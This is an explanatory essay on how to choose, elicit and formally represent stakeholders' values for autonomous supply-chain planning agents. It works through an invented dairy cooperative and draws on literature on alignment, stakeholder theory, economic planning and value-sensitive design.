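# Choosing and formally representing stakeholders' values for autonomous planning agents

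## What a planning agent decides, and where values enter

An autonomous planning agent is software that chooses a sequence of actions towards an objective and carries it out without a person approving each step. In a business that makes and delivers goods, the agent decides what to produce, what to store and where to send it. These decisions also determine who earns money, who faces shortages and who works nights. *Value alignment* is computer scientists' term for the problem of fitting an agent's choices to what people consider important. The technical side of the problem is getting an agent to act on a given set of values, and the normative side is deciding what those values should be. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and found much less work on the normative side, most of it rather abstract.

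*Will bots take over the supply chain?* (Xu, Mak and Brintrup, 2021) reviews 132 studies of supply chain agents, the earliest from 1993. It defines an intelligent agent as a program that pursues goals with the tools available to it, reacts to changes around it and can communicate with people or other agents. The review excludes pure simulations, in which agents only imitate a supply chain so that people can test hypothetical scenarios. Industry was slow to let agents act on real orders and stock, which the paper attributes to immature technology, poor fit with existing software and a lack of trust.

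### The parts of a planning agent

*DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reorders stock for Tmall, an online shopping platform of the Chinese company Alibaba. The agent has the same parts as any other planning agent.

The *state* is what the agent has to go on at the moment of decision. For each product in each warehouse, that means the units on hand, the shipments already on their way, and facts such as the supplier, the profit margin and coming promotions. The *action* is a single number, the quantity to order. Because an order takes days to arrive, the agent also needs a *forecast*, and its inputs include short-term and long-term predictions of demand. A *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action. In Alibaba's case a neural network sets a target for total stock, and the order makes up the difference:

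$$\text{order} = \max\{\text{target} - \text{stock on hand and on the way},\ 0\}$$

If the target is 500 units and 380 are on hand or in transit, the agent orders 120. At the next review, it starts again from the current stock, which is called *replanning*. The *objective* is the quantity the agent tries to maximize or minimize, and *constraints* are limits that no plan may break, such as warehouse space or a budget.

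### Optimisers, learned policies and language models

In a classical optimiser, people write the objective and the constraints as formulas, and a solver or a fixed rule finds the best plan under them. In *How agentic AI will change supply planning from firefighting to foresight*, an industry view, Monn and Grundler of Siemens list low inventory, high delivery service and smooth production as objectives that such tools have to balance. Anybody who can read the formula can see how it balances these objectives.

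With a learned policy, people still write the objective, but training produces the rule for reaching it from many simulated runs over past data. In *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025), Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, all at Amazon, train policies only on records that a company would have, with no assumption about the shape of demand. One of their test cases is perishable stock. One drawback, according to Xie and colleagues, is that off-the-shelf learning methods give orders that are hard to interpret, which is one reason they built the target-stock rule into their own method.

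An agent built on a language model takes its instructions, at least in part, as ordinary text. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) tests such agents in the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s. Each week, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide how much to order from the next one up. Only the retailer sees customer demand, and both surplus stock and unfilled orders cost money. In the best configuration, the agents' average costs over 30 games were up to 80% lower than those of student teams.

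The same agents placed different orders in identical games, and the spread grew from the retailer up to the factory and from week to week. This spread matters because a bad week affects a customer at the end of the chain more than the average does. For many of the earlier models, total cost varied between identical runs by 13% to 46% of its mean, and two models broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well follow rules better. The spread between runs looks harder to remove. Sampling several answers and combining them did not eliminate it, although further training and hard limits on orders both reduced the extremes.

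Mixed designs are common. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compares an inventory formula alone, a language model alone, a model that receives the formula's recommendation and may override it, and a model that only supplies the formula's inputs. The design affects where to look for the agent's values. An optimiser's values are in its formula, a learned policy's are in both its formula and its training data, and a language model's are partly in the wording of the prompt and partly in tendencies the model already had.

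### How far companies let agents act alone

As of October 2025, Alibaba's policy managed replenishment for every product on Tmall, covering over a million combinations of product and warehouse. This is the company's own account, as several of the paper's authors work there, but it describes a system in daily use. *ORPR* (2025) reports a much smaller case at JD.com, another Chinese retailer, where a learned model managed the stock of 331 products in the same month.

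Most other figures come from surveys, often by firms with something to sell, and the large numbers come from consultants and vendors. Deloitte's *The agentic supply chain* reports that the freight company C.H. Robinson has more than 30 agents, which have processed over three million shipment tasks. *Autonomous Supply Chain* (2026), from the planning software vendor SAP, mentions a farm equipment maker with more than 1,000 agents, but reports that 90% of AI use cases remain in the pilot stage. In the *RELEX Report* (2026), a survey of 514 managers for the vendor RELEX Solutions, 10% would trust AI to make fully independent supply chain decisions, while 54% wanted recommendations that people finalise. A survey by the consultancy Capgemini, cited in MHL News' *Reinventing Supply Chains with Human-Agent Operations*, found that 25% of executives expected full automation within three to five years,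 down from 37% in 2025.

In March, the research firm Gartner (2026) predicted that 60% of supply chain disruptions would resolve without human intervention by 2031. In October, it expected only 5% of organisations that automate planning to make at least a tenth of their planning decisions autonomously by 2030, according to IT-Online's *Supply chain autonomous planning will see gradual growth* (2026). Both forecasts can be true if disruptions are a small and fairly routine share of all planning. Gartner (2026) also predicted in April that 60% of companies with supply chain software would have adopted agentic features by 2030, up from 5% in 2025. A company can have these features for years before letting them make many decisions, which helps to explain the gap between the first two forecasts.

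The Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Mecalux, a warehouse technology vendor, surveyed nearly 2,000 professionals about what agents do without approval. According to MHL News' *AI Will Make 25% of Warehouse Decisions for 50% of Companies*, agents move inventory on their own in 51% of the use cases, make commitments to customers in 22% and make financial decisions in 12%. In a shortage, sending stock to one warehouse means that people near another can't buy it, though companies seem to regard stock movements as harmless. Gieger and Metzger (2026), the latter an executive at SAP, include choosing which customer to put first in a shortage among the everyday decisions that agents can help to make, in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*.

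### A dairy cooperative with three plans

In an invented example, a dairy cooperative produces 400 crates a week. The cooperative earns 50 euros on each crate it sells to a supermarket chain. It supplies two villages at cost, so it earns nothing on those crates. Keeping a crate in cold storage costs 12.50 euros. Village One needs 120 crates a week and Village Two needs 80. The cooperative's planning agent chooses among three plans.

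| Plan | Chain | Village One | Village Two | Stored | Margin (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 360 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 18,000 |
| B | 108 | 120 | 60 | 112 | 4,000 |
| C | 220 | 60 | 40 | 80 | 10,000 |

Plan B's margin, for instance, is 108 × 50 − 112 × 12.50 = 4,000 euros. Plan B stores 112 crates even though Village Two is 20 short. A real cooperative would want a reason for that, perhaps a full lorry or fear of a poor week ahead, but the example assumes these three plans are the only options.

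Suppose the manager tells the agent to maximise margin. It picks plan A, and Village Two gets no milk. The *objective* ranks the chain above the village, even though nobody stated that ranking, because it counts a crate at the chain as 50 euros and a crate in a village as zero. The deployed objective at Tmall also contains a ranking. It combines the share of days on which a product sells out, which disappoints shoppers, with the average number of days that stock sits on hand, using weights that somebody chose. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), those weights make a drop of one percentage point in sell-outs worth about as much as two fewer days of stock on hand.

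*Constraints* also reflect values. Long and colleagues gave each agent in the Beer Game a fixed budget that its orders could not exceed, which limited panic buying. In a real supply chain, the same cap would also stop a poor retailer from ordering what its customers need. Requiring the dairy's agent to meet at least half of each village's demand would rule out plan A before anyone compared margins.

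Values also enter through the *data*. Sales records show what people bought, but not what they would have bought if more had been in stock. Alibaba therefore estimates the missing demand from when a product sold out. If a dairy skipped this step and forecast demand from deliveries alone, after a month of plan A it would predict that Village Two wants no milk.

Finally, values enter through the choice of *which effects to measure*. Tmall's sell-out rate counts days, so a day when one shopper cannot buy the product weighs as much as a day when a thousand cannot. The dairy's weekly margin includes the cost of storing crates but not their later sale, which could bring in up to 5,600 euros more under plan B if the chain bought all 112. The margin also leaves out night work.

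### Values, preferences and norms

An agent's *stakeholders* are the people who use it or bear the effects of its plans. Direct stakeholders, such as the dairy's manager, deal with the agent, while indirect stakeholders, such as a family in Village Two, are only affected by its plans. The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, here the cooperative. McKinlay and colleagues found that the research literature concentrates on developers and users, which in the dairy's case would leave out both villages.

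A *value* is something that a person or group considers important and uses to judge plans, such as income, rest or access to food. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition of values as abstract concepts that guide behaviour and whose interpretation depends on context. Software can't compute with such abstract concepts directly, so it needs a *grounding*, a rule for determining how far a plan satisfies a value in a given setting.

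An earlier paper by much the same group, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, puts this formally. A value $v_i$ is at first only a label. Its grounding is a ranking of the plans, ties allowed, from least to most in line with the value, and a function $A_i$ expresses that ranking by giving each plan $e$ a number. A *value system* is one person's overall ranking of the plans, which combines these separate rankings according to the person's priorities. The paper represents the priorities by *value weights*, positive numbers that add up to 1:

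$$A(e) = w_1 A_1(e) + w_2 A_2(e) + \dots + w_m A_m(e)$$

Maximising margin is the extreme case in which income has all the weight. The paper also assumes that people in one society broadly share a grounding even where their weights differ. This assumption is convenient, but the paper acknowledges that people may understand a value differently. A supermarket buyer and a villager, for example, might well disagree about what counts as access.

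A *preference* is narrower than a value because it only ranks particular options. McKinlay and colleagues found researchers using "preferences", "values" and "goals" interchangeably. This causes trouble because people can share a preference for different reasons. At the dairy, a farmer who belongs to the cooperative and a worker on the packing line may both prefer plan A to plan B, the farmer for the money and the worker for the shorter nights. They would disagree about a fourth plan that brought more money but also more night work, and an agent that had recorded only their preferences between A and B could not have predicted this. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) therefore holds that autonomous systems should align with values rather than preferences.

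A *norm* is a rule about what an agent must, may or must not do, such as the requirement to meet half of each village's demand. People often adopt a norm for the sake of a value, which here is access. Plans can provide access to different degrees, but this norm only separates plans that meet the requirement from those that don't. Plans B and C both meet it, so the norm doesn't capture how much better B is for the villages.

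Three simple groundings are enough for the dairy. Income is the margin divided by 20,000 euros, which is what all 400 crates would earn at the chain. Access is the share of the villages' combined demand that the plan meets. Other measures of access are possible and can change the result. Rest is the share of shifts without overtime or night work.

| Plan | Income | Access | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
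| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Plan A is best for income and rest, plan B is best for access, and plan C lies between them on all three. No plan is best on all three, so the scores alone don't determine which one to choose.

To use this table to make a decision, the cooperative has to decide whose values should count, find those people, and learn what they care about. It has to check that each measure captures what they mean by the value, choose how to write down priorities, and estimate each stakeholder's actual priorities. If these differ, it must combine them into a single basis for the decision. Once it has done this, it can build the result into the planner, test how the agent behaves, and revise the values when test results or stakeholder feedback justify it.

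## Whose values should govern the plan

The cooperative has to decide whose values the agent should follow before it can program any in. The farmers who own the cooperative, the packers, the supermarket's shoppers and the residents of the two villages would not all choose the same plan, and a better forecast or a faster solver would not resolve their disagreement.

### The operator's goals and society's goals

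Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two kinds of AI alignment. A *directly aligned* system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, the person or organisation running it, regardless of the effects on anyone else. A *socially aligned* system pursues goals consistent with those of society and takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

In one of their examples, the owner of a social network builds a recommendation system to maximise user engagement and finds that it increases political polarisation. If this dismays him, he gave the system too narrow a goal, and direct alignment has failed. If he doesn't mind and changes nothing, the system is doing what he wants, and the failure is one of social alignment. The software and its effects are the same in both cases, so inspecting the software can't show which kind of failure it is.

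The gap between the two kinds of alignment comes from *externalities*, which are effects on people who did not agree to them and receive no compensation. At the dairy, the agent that maximises margin picks plan A, which sends the villages 40 crates, compared with 100 under C and 180 under B. Suppose that each crate is worth $v$ euros more to the villagers than they pay for it, because the alternative is a long drive or no milk at all. The cooperative sells to them at cost, so none of this benefit appears in its accounts. The value of a plan to the cooperative and the villages together is

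$$\text{total} = \text{margin} + v \times \text{crates sent to the villages}$$

Plan A is worth $18{,}000 + 40v$ and plan B is worth $4{,}000 + 180v$. The two are equal when $v$ is 100 euros, with A better below that and B better above it. At 120 euros, for example, A is worth 22,800 and B 25,600. The agent picks A whatever $v$ is, because its objective doesn't include $v$. *Internalising* the externality means adding $v$ to the objective.

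This doesn't mean eliminating all harm. Korinek and Balwit think that a system that displaces some jobs may still be worth having. In the dairy's case, the sum ranks plan A first whenever $v$ is under 100, even though Village Two gets nothing, and never ranks plan C first. A fuller sum would include the packers' nights and the benefit to the chain's shoppers, both of which would probably raise the threshold.

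A serious objection is that Village Two has lost nothing, since it had no right to the milk. When a company improves its product and takes customers from a rival, the rival suffers a loss it never agreed to. Korinek and Balwit point out that society permits such losses as long as competition benefits consumers and the companies obey the law. Calling an effect an externality therefore doesn't show that it is wrong, and someone still has to decide which losses people should have to accept.

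### The owner's values, within the law

The simplest view is that the agent should serve its owner and obey the law. The economist Milton Friedman argued that a company's managers work for its owners and should make as much money for them as society's rules allow. In his view, managers who spend profits on a cause they like are spending other people's money.

The argument looks even stronger for software. People who delegate decisions to an agent need to predict what it will do, and an agent that sent milk to Village Two because of its own view of justice would be acting on values that nobody had chosen or checked. The owner also bears the loss when a plan goes wrong, and it is clear whom to sue.

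All this assumes that the law addresses the harm the owner ignores, but often it doesn't, or doesn't yet. Korinek and Balwit give the example of surveillance, which once took so much labour that governments reserved it for a few important targets. Legal limits on mass surveillance would have been redundant then, but they became necessary when AI made surveillance far less labour-intensive. Something similar could happen in distribution. A dispatcher who has served a village for years is unlikely to reconsider every week whether to drop it, but an agent can do this for every village at almost no cost.

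Owners can want more than money. Some of the dairy's farmers may live in the villages, and they could tell the agent to supply the villages first. This helps as long as the owners are decent and well informed. Korinek and Balwit accept that a perfectly altruistic operator would solve the social problem, but only while he is right about what society wants. If he is wrong, or if society changes its mind, he becomes a dictator despite his good intentions.

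### Everyone with a stake, or everyone affected

The management scholar R. Edward Freeman made the best-known case for a wider answer. He argued that managers should run a company for its workers, suppliers, customers and neighbours as well as its shareholders, because it depends on all of them. The dairy, for example, needs people willing to pack milk at night.

Critics of this view worry that a manager who answers to everybody can justify anything, because almost any plan helps somebody. Low wages help customers, for example, and high prices help workers. Software reduces this problem slightly, because an agent that optimises for several groups needs written priorities among them, which outsiders could read and check for changes. This is less true of an agent built on a language model, and in either case the worry still applies to whoever writes the priorities.

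Freeman's definition of a stakeholder includes anyone the company affects, but a company drawing up the list will naturally think first of the people it needs. Village Two brings in no profit, and the dairy could drop it without anyone in the office noticing. The *all-affected principle* in political theory starts instead with the people affected. It holds that they should have a say in the decision, because anyone with power over others owes them a justification.

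It is hard to know where to stop when applying this principle. A new plan at the dairy affects drivers, feed suppliers, a rival dairy, the rival's workers and, to a tiny degree, everyone who breathes the lorries' exhaust. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, uses "principal" for anyone whose goals serve as the standard, including people whom the system only affects. In his account, if "human values" means the values that all principals share, each new principal can only shrink the set, and for humanity as a whole it is effectively empty. Principals still share abstract words such as justice and welfare, but a planner cannot use those to rank deliveries.

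Supporters can answer that people can have a say without having an equal vote. Their influence could be proportional to what they stand to lose, which would give Village Two a lot of influence and a distant pedestrian almost none. This is a sensible answer, but someone would then have to judge how much each person stands to lose, which is also hard.

LaCroix argues that it makes no sense to call a system aligned without saying for whom. He separates three sources of misalignment, and the dairy could suffer from all of them. Margin might be a poor measure of what the farmers want, which is a problem with objectives. The villagers might have no way of finding out why the milk stopped, which is a problem of information. And the agent might serve the farmers perfectly at the villages' expense, which is a problem about principals. Fixing one doesn't fix the others and can make them worse. For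 instance, adding the villagers as principals makes the objective harder to write. LaCroix concludes that alignment is mostly a matter of governance: who sets the objective, who can inspect the system and who can contest its decisions.

### Public decisions and fair principles

A company that would rather not make these judgements could leave them to the public. Democratic law has an authority that a company's own code of ethics lacks, because the losers had a vote and can try again at the next election. But the public has no complete ranking of plans. A majority can prefer a first option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, under a few mild conditions, no method of combining people's rankings always produces a consistent ranking except letting one person decide.

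Korinek and Balwit propose relying on the values people agree on. If nearly everyone accepts the norm of meeting half of each village's demand, plans B and C rank above plan A but not above each other. By Korinek and Balwit's definition, the agent would be socially aligned if it chose either B or C. If society sets only that minimum and leaves the rest to the owner, an agent maximising margin would choose C, although C never wins when the benefits are added up.

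The approach resolves fewer questions for larger groups, because they agree on less. A village may have a shared view about milk, whereas humanity agrees on little beyond such things as avoiding its own extinction. When people disagree about a question, they sometimes still agree that companies should be free to choose. If they don't agree on that either, any choice the agent makes will be contentious.

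Another idea is to find the correct moral theory and build it into the agent. Some philosophers oppose this because thoughtful, decent people disagree about morality, and evidence and argument don't bring them to agreement. Even someone who found the correct theory couldn't prove it to everyone else, so building it into a powerful system would mean imposing it on them. Learning values from data doesn't solve this problem, because someone still has to choose whose behaviour the system learns from, and people sometimes behave badly. These philosophers instead propose looking for principles that people with different moralities can all accept as fair, each for their own reasons.

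Human rights are one possible source of values for the plan, since several religious and philosophical traditions support them. They include a right to food, which is relevant to Village Two. However, they mainly bind states, and rights to receive something have less support worldwide than rights not to be harmed.

In John Rawls's *veil of ignorance* thought experiment, people choose the rules without knowing who they will be. Someone who might turn out to live in Village Two would have good reason to reject plan A. A very cautious person would want the worse-supplied village to do as well as possible, and so would choose plan B. The worse-supplied village gets 75% of what it needs under plan B, 50% under plan C and nothing under plan A.

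People could also choose the principles by discussion and a vote. LaCroix is wary of relying on fair procedures alone. Even if everyone accepts the procedure, the agent's measures may be inaccurate, its workings may be hidden, and people with more power or expertise tend to have more influence over the result. These problems are good reasons to watch the procedure closely, but they are at least as strong an objection to letting the owner choose.

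### Willingness to pay

In a market, goods tend to go to whoever will pay the most for them, and an agent that maximises margin follows this rule. A good argument for the rule is that paying costs people something, so what they pay is better evidence of what they want than what they tell a researcher, and nobody has to judge whether their reasons are good. The chain pays 50 euros a crate above cost, and the villagers could outbid it if they wanted the milk more.

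But a bid depends on how much money people have as well as how much they want the milk. Korinek and Balwit describe the special case in which society adds up everyone's consumption and counts a euro's worth the same whoever receives it. Under that rule, a café that will pay 50 euros extra for a crate of milk for its coffee comes before a poor family that can afford only 10 euros for its children's breakfasts.

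Economists usually reply that governments should deal with poverty through taxes and benefits and leave the price of milk alone, so that the family can decide for itself what it needs most. This is often good policy, but an agent that allocates milk by price because it assumes the government has dealt with poverty will do harm wherever the government hasn't.

Purchases are also an imperfect guide to welfare. In *Max*, Parson (2020) notes that people sometimes make choices that clearly harm them, but he also sees a threat to liberty in letting others decide what people need.

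### What the law already requires

The law rules out some plans whatever the owner thinks, usually by placing duties on the operator, which then has to make its software comply. Korinek and Balwit point out that this is enough only if the operator obeys the law and the system does what the operator intends. Because either condition can fail, they also favour rules that apply to AI systems directly. Such rules can be easier to enforce. For example, it was difficult to prove that individual loan officers were biased, and it is easier to prove that an algorithm is.

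In the European Union, competition law forbids rivals to fix prices or divide up customers, whether in person or through software. The dairy's agent therefore can't agree with a rival's agent to take one village each. Labour law generally limits the working week to an average of 48 hours and guarantees 11 hours of rest a day, with further limits on night work, so the agent can't always meet a rush order by extending shifts. Consumer law forbids companies to mislead people about prices or availability.

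The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure that the risks remaining after safety measures are acceptable, but according to *Acceptable Misalignment*, the Act doesn't fully determine how to judge what is acceptable. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. An agent that only plans crates would probably not count as high-risk, but one that assigned shifts based on workers' behaviour might.

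Unless the dairy dominates its market or has signed a contract, none of these laws is likely to make it supply Village Two.

### From one company to a whole economy

People who dislike a plan made by a public distributor's agent, such as one that allocates vaccines or school meals, usually have nowhere else to go. By contrast, a village dropped by a private dairy may be served by another. The owner's-values view has little appeal for a public distributor, since it holds the goods on the public's behalf. Korinek and Balwit's ideal of social alignment requires that society have a complete ranking of the options and that society itself run the system. A public distributor comes close to meeting the second condition, but not the first.

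LaCroix expects alignment to become harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more varied groups of people, though he presents this as a structural claim, not a measured result. His example of an easy case is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which has a narrow task, a goal that is easy to formalise and few people with a direct stake. If he is right, an agent that planned a whole economy would be close to the hardest possible case.

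Economists have debated planning on this scale for a century. Ludwig von Mises argued in 1922 that planners could not match a market, because the information they needed existed only in the prices that competition produces. Oskar Lange replied that planners could find the right prices by trial and error. In 1945, Friedrich Hayek argued that local conditions were too varied, and changed too quickly, for any planner to keep up. He also stressed *tacit knowledge*, skill that people have but can't put into words. In a reply published in 1967, after his death, Lange wrote that computers had made the problem easy.

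Parson revisits the debate with a thought experiment about three versions of an AI called Max, which has unlimited computing power but has to get its data from somewhere. People still work and choose what to buy, and companies still exist.

*Quantity Max* tells each company what it will receive and what it must produce. Even if Max's calculations are perfect, managers can cut quality or mistreat workers in ways that Max can't detect. *Price Max* sets every price and leaves companies to seek profits, which gives managers better incentives, but it has to obtain or estimate all the information that market prices reflect. *Pigovian Max*, which Parson finds the most promising, lets buyers and sellers agree on a price and then adds a tax or subsidy to account for the sale's effects on other people. Economists call such taxes Pigovian after Arthur Pigou.

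The dairy's sum shows how the third version would work. If Max paid the cooperative a subsidy of $v$ euros for every crate sold to a village, the cooperative's margin would equal the total calculated earlier. With $v$ at 120, an agent that maximized only margin would choose plan B without any change to its goals. But Max would have to know $v$, and there is no market price for it because the villagers have never had to pay it.

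I think that this is where Hayek's objection has most force.

Parson considers it plausible that the data on production now exist, since companies such as Amazon already plan huge networks internally, though he concedes that tacit knowledge could still be a problem. Valuations are harder to obtain. On a strong reading of Hayek, a villager only works out what she would give up for a crate of milk when she has to choose between milk and something else, so a sensor couldn't pick it up in advance. Governments use surveys to value things like cleaner air, but Parson calls the present methods crude. He is confident that Max would do better, but more computing power may not help much if people have no settled valuation to find.

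A planner can look for the best use of known products and methods, but it is also difficult to plan for entrepreneurs, who bet on products that nobody has asked for yet. A planner that relied on this year's tables of what each industry uses and makes would, at best, reproduce this year's economy exactly, several years late. According to one story about the last years of the Soviet Union, the planners' computers predicted a demand for stacked heels, but the fashion had passed by the time the factories had their orders.

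Parson suggests that Max could run small experiments by proposing products to companies, offering favourable prices and watching what sells. This might well produce a new flavour of yoghurt, but for larger inventions he thinks Max would have to do research itself or reward people who did.

Some supporters of computerised planning accept much of this criticism and want something more modest, a public institution that works alongside the market. It would guarantee basics such as food and shoes, promote goods that people can use to make many other things, and leave most production decisions to people on the spot. To stop anyone from using it to gain power, its staff would serve for only five to seven years, alongside citizens chosen by lot. Those citizens would still disagree about what to produce, so they would need a way to settle whose values came first.

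A larger planner can do more damage if it has the wrong values. If Max adjusted every transaction separately, it could charge poor buyers less and tax employers who make their workers miserable. Parson warns that it could just as easily penalise grumpy people or those with unpopular religious beliefs. Majority support wouldn't make such penalties acceptable, which suggests that an economy-wide planner would need firm limits on what it may take into account, whoever sets its goals.

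### Those who cannot speak for themselves

Dairy farming also affects cows, calves and people not yet born, who will live with the methane it produces. None of them can fill in a questionnaire, but it would be hard to defend leaving them out for that reason, since babies can't fill one in either and their interests still count.

People who claim to speak for animals or future generations may be speaking for themselves, and those they represent can't dismiss them. Giving the job to someone with limited powers and no financial stake in the plan reduces this risk. An independent vet could set minimum conditions for the herd, for example. Wales has a commissioner who advises public bodies on how their decisions will affect future generations.

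Future people may also greatly outnumber the living, so their interests could overwhelm everyone else's if each person counted equally. A fixed limit avoids this problem. Parson describes how Max could start from a cap on some environmental burden, perhaps one set by a political process, and then look for the best way to stay under it. The dairy's agent could treat its emissions the same way.

### A test for standing

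In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum writes that designers who base an AI system's ethics on people's views must choose whose views count (*standing*), how to find out what those views are (*measurement*), and how to combine them (*aggregation*). Designers make these choices even when they don't notice. If a dairy trains its planning agent on sales records alone, it gives standing only to the people who bought milk.

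*Acceptable Misalignment* offers some help in deciding who has standing. It starts from the premise that no system will match everyone's values, partly because whoever selects the values may not represent everybody and partly because values change. The remaining risk is acceptable only if it is limited, publicly justifiable and open to later reassessment. Frequent failures may be tolerable if their effects are easy to repair, but even a very unlikely failure may be unacceptable if the harm is irreversible. Even a small risk can be unfair if it all falls on workers or vulnerable users. People may put up with a system because they lack information or alternatives, so their acceptance doesn't show that it treats them fairly. The paper is about robots that keep learning after deployment, but these points apply equally well to milk deliveries.

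They suggest four questions to ask about any group: whether the plan affects it, how severely, whether the group can leave, and whether it has another remedy. For plan A, the answers might look like this.

| Group | Effect of plan A | Severity | Can it leave? | Other remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village Two | No milk | High if there is no other supplier | Only by travelling or moving | None |
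| Packers | Overtime or night work in half of shifts | Moderate | Yes, if there are other jobs nearby | Contract, union, labour law |
| Supermarket chain | 360 crates | Low | Yes | Contract |
| Rival dairy | Competition for the chain's orders | Low to moderate | Yes, by finding other customers | Competition law |

A group should have standing if the plan affects it severely and it can neither leave nor get help elsewhere. If it can realistically do either, the right to information and a way to complain may be enough. Village Two clearly qualifies. The packers are a less clear case, but a packer in an area with no other employers can't really leave, and labour law only sets a minimum. It seems best to include groups like this, since consulting one group too many takes some time, while leaving one out can mean that nobody notices the harm.

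The cows don't appear in the table because all three plans use the same 400 crates of milk, so the choice among them makes little difference to the herd. The cows would have a strong claim to be included in a decision about how much milk to produce.

Standing doesn't give a group a veto or determine how much weight its values should get. The cooperative shouldn't answer the four questions alone, because it has a financial interest in keeping the list of groups short, and because the people of Village Two know better than the manager whether they can buy milk anywhere else.

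## Finding stakeholders and their values with value-sensitive design

The cooperative now has to find the people its plans affect and ask them what matters to them. *Value-sensitive design* is a method for doing this while the software is still being designed. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn of the University of Washington began the work that led to it, and designers have since used it for web browsers, medical implants and city planning.

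### Three kinds of investigation

In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning divide value-sensitive design into three kinds of investigation. In a *conceptual* investigation, designers work out whom the system will affect, what those people may value, what each value means and where values may conflict. In an *empirical* investigation, they interview, survey or observe the people concerned. In a *technical* investigation, they examine which values existing software helps or hinders, or design software to support the values they have found. Designers repeat all three investigations because the results of one often change the others.

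One early project concerned cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. The team first defined informed consent by five criteria: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. It then judged five years of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer releases against them. In 1999, both browsers still accepted every cookie by default, as they had in 1995. The team rebuilt part of the Mozilla browser to make cookies visible as they arrived, and tested the changes. This work led it to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, because people who get too many requests for consent start to answer them without thinking. An agent that asked the dairy's manager to approve every lorry would cause the same problem.

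### A first round at the dairy

Suppose the dairy's team consists of the manager, the agent's developer and an outside researcher. Public Sphere Project's *Value Sensitive Design* recommends starting from a value, a technology or a context of use, whichever is most central to the work. The dairy already has the software, so the team starts from the technology and asks who receives the agent's output and who is only affected by the results.

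| Group | Contact with the agent | What the plan changes for them | What they may value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers who own the cooperative | Direct: they read its weekly results | Earnings | Income |
| Drivers | Direct: they follow its route lists | Hours and distances | Rest, safety |
| Night staff | Indirect: a foreman writes the rota | Overtime and night shifts | Rest |
| Supermarket chain | Direct: it receives order confirmations | Milk on the shelves | Reliable supply |
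| Villagers | Indirect | Whether milk arrives | Access to food |
| People near the cold store | Indirect | Noise from lorries and cooling units | Sleep |

The last column is guesswork until somebody asks these people. The team should also record why it included each group. According to *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017), the reasons for leaving a group out can matter just as much. The four questions about standing would supply reasons for both including and excluding groups.

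A person can belong to more than one group, like a farmer who lives in Village Two. In one study from the survey, people judged a phone app for monitoring teenagers. They first imagined being a parent who used the app, and then being a parent whose child had a friend whose parents used it. The dairy could likewise ask its farmers to judge plan A as owners and then as villagers.

The outside researcher should do the interviews, since night staff may not want to criticise the rota in front of the manager. Friedman and colleagues recommend asking whether a feature is all right or not all right, and why. The researcher could ask whether it is all right for the agent to skip a village when the chain orders more milk, then present two opposing opinions and ask which is closer to the person's own. She could also ask about problems of different scale, such as one missed delivery, two in a row, or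 a month without milk. She would then sort the answers into categories, each with a definition and sample answers, so that someone else could check her sorting.

Suppose several villagers say they could cope with a short delivery if they knew about it by Wednesday. Nobody on the team had thought of advance notice, so the team adds it to the list and returns to the conceptual work to define it.

Meanwhile, the developer checks what the software can represent. If it records deliveries by route and one lorry serves both villages, the record for plan A will show that the route received 40 of the 200 crates it needed, but not that Village Two received none. UrbanSim, a program that simulates how cities grow, had a similar problem. Some residents cared about walkable neighbourhoods, but modelling walking requires a finer map than modelling car traffic, so the program could support that value only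 if its developers changed the map.

Some problems can be solved outside the software. At one large software company, designers of a shared knowledge base let people post anonymously, and also worked out management rules on whether contributions should count in annual reviews. Similarly, the dairy could text the villages every Wednesday to tell them what to expect. It could do this under any of the three plans, so giving notice doesn't have to affect the choice of plan.

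### How a group goes missing

Friedman and colleagues point out that designers often built medical records systems for hospitals, doctors, nurses and insurers but gave too little thought to patients' privacy.

They also describe a project in which researchers showed live video of a public plaza to people in offices without windows. The office workers were the obvious people to study, but the camera filmed everyone who crossed the plaza, so the researchers surveyed 750 passers-by and interviewed another 30. More women than men worried about their privacy, and men who had been filmed worried more than men who had watched the screen. Studying only the office workers would have underestimated the objections.

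At the dairy, the team is most likely to overlook the people who live near the cold store. They have no contract with the cooperative and may never buy its milk. Suppose the team leaves them out and the agent adopts plan B, which stores the most milk. Lorries then arrive before dawn and the cooling units run all night, but plan B's scores for income, access and rest are the same as they would be if nobody lived nearby.

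The omission would first show up in places the agent doesn't monitor, such as a letter to the town council or an argument between a driver and a neighbour. If the council then banned lorries before seven, the agent would record only late deliveries. To catch this earlier, the team could read local complaints and ask every interviewee who else the plan affects. Before the agent starts work, the team could then insulate the cooling units and move the lorries to the afternoon. With noise and notice dealt with separately, the plans still differ on income, access and rest.

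### Ready lists and values from the setting

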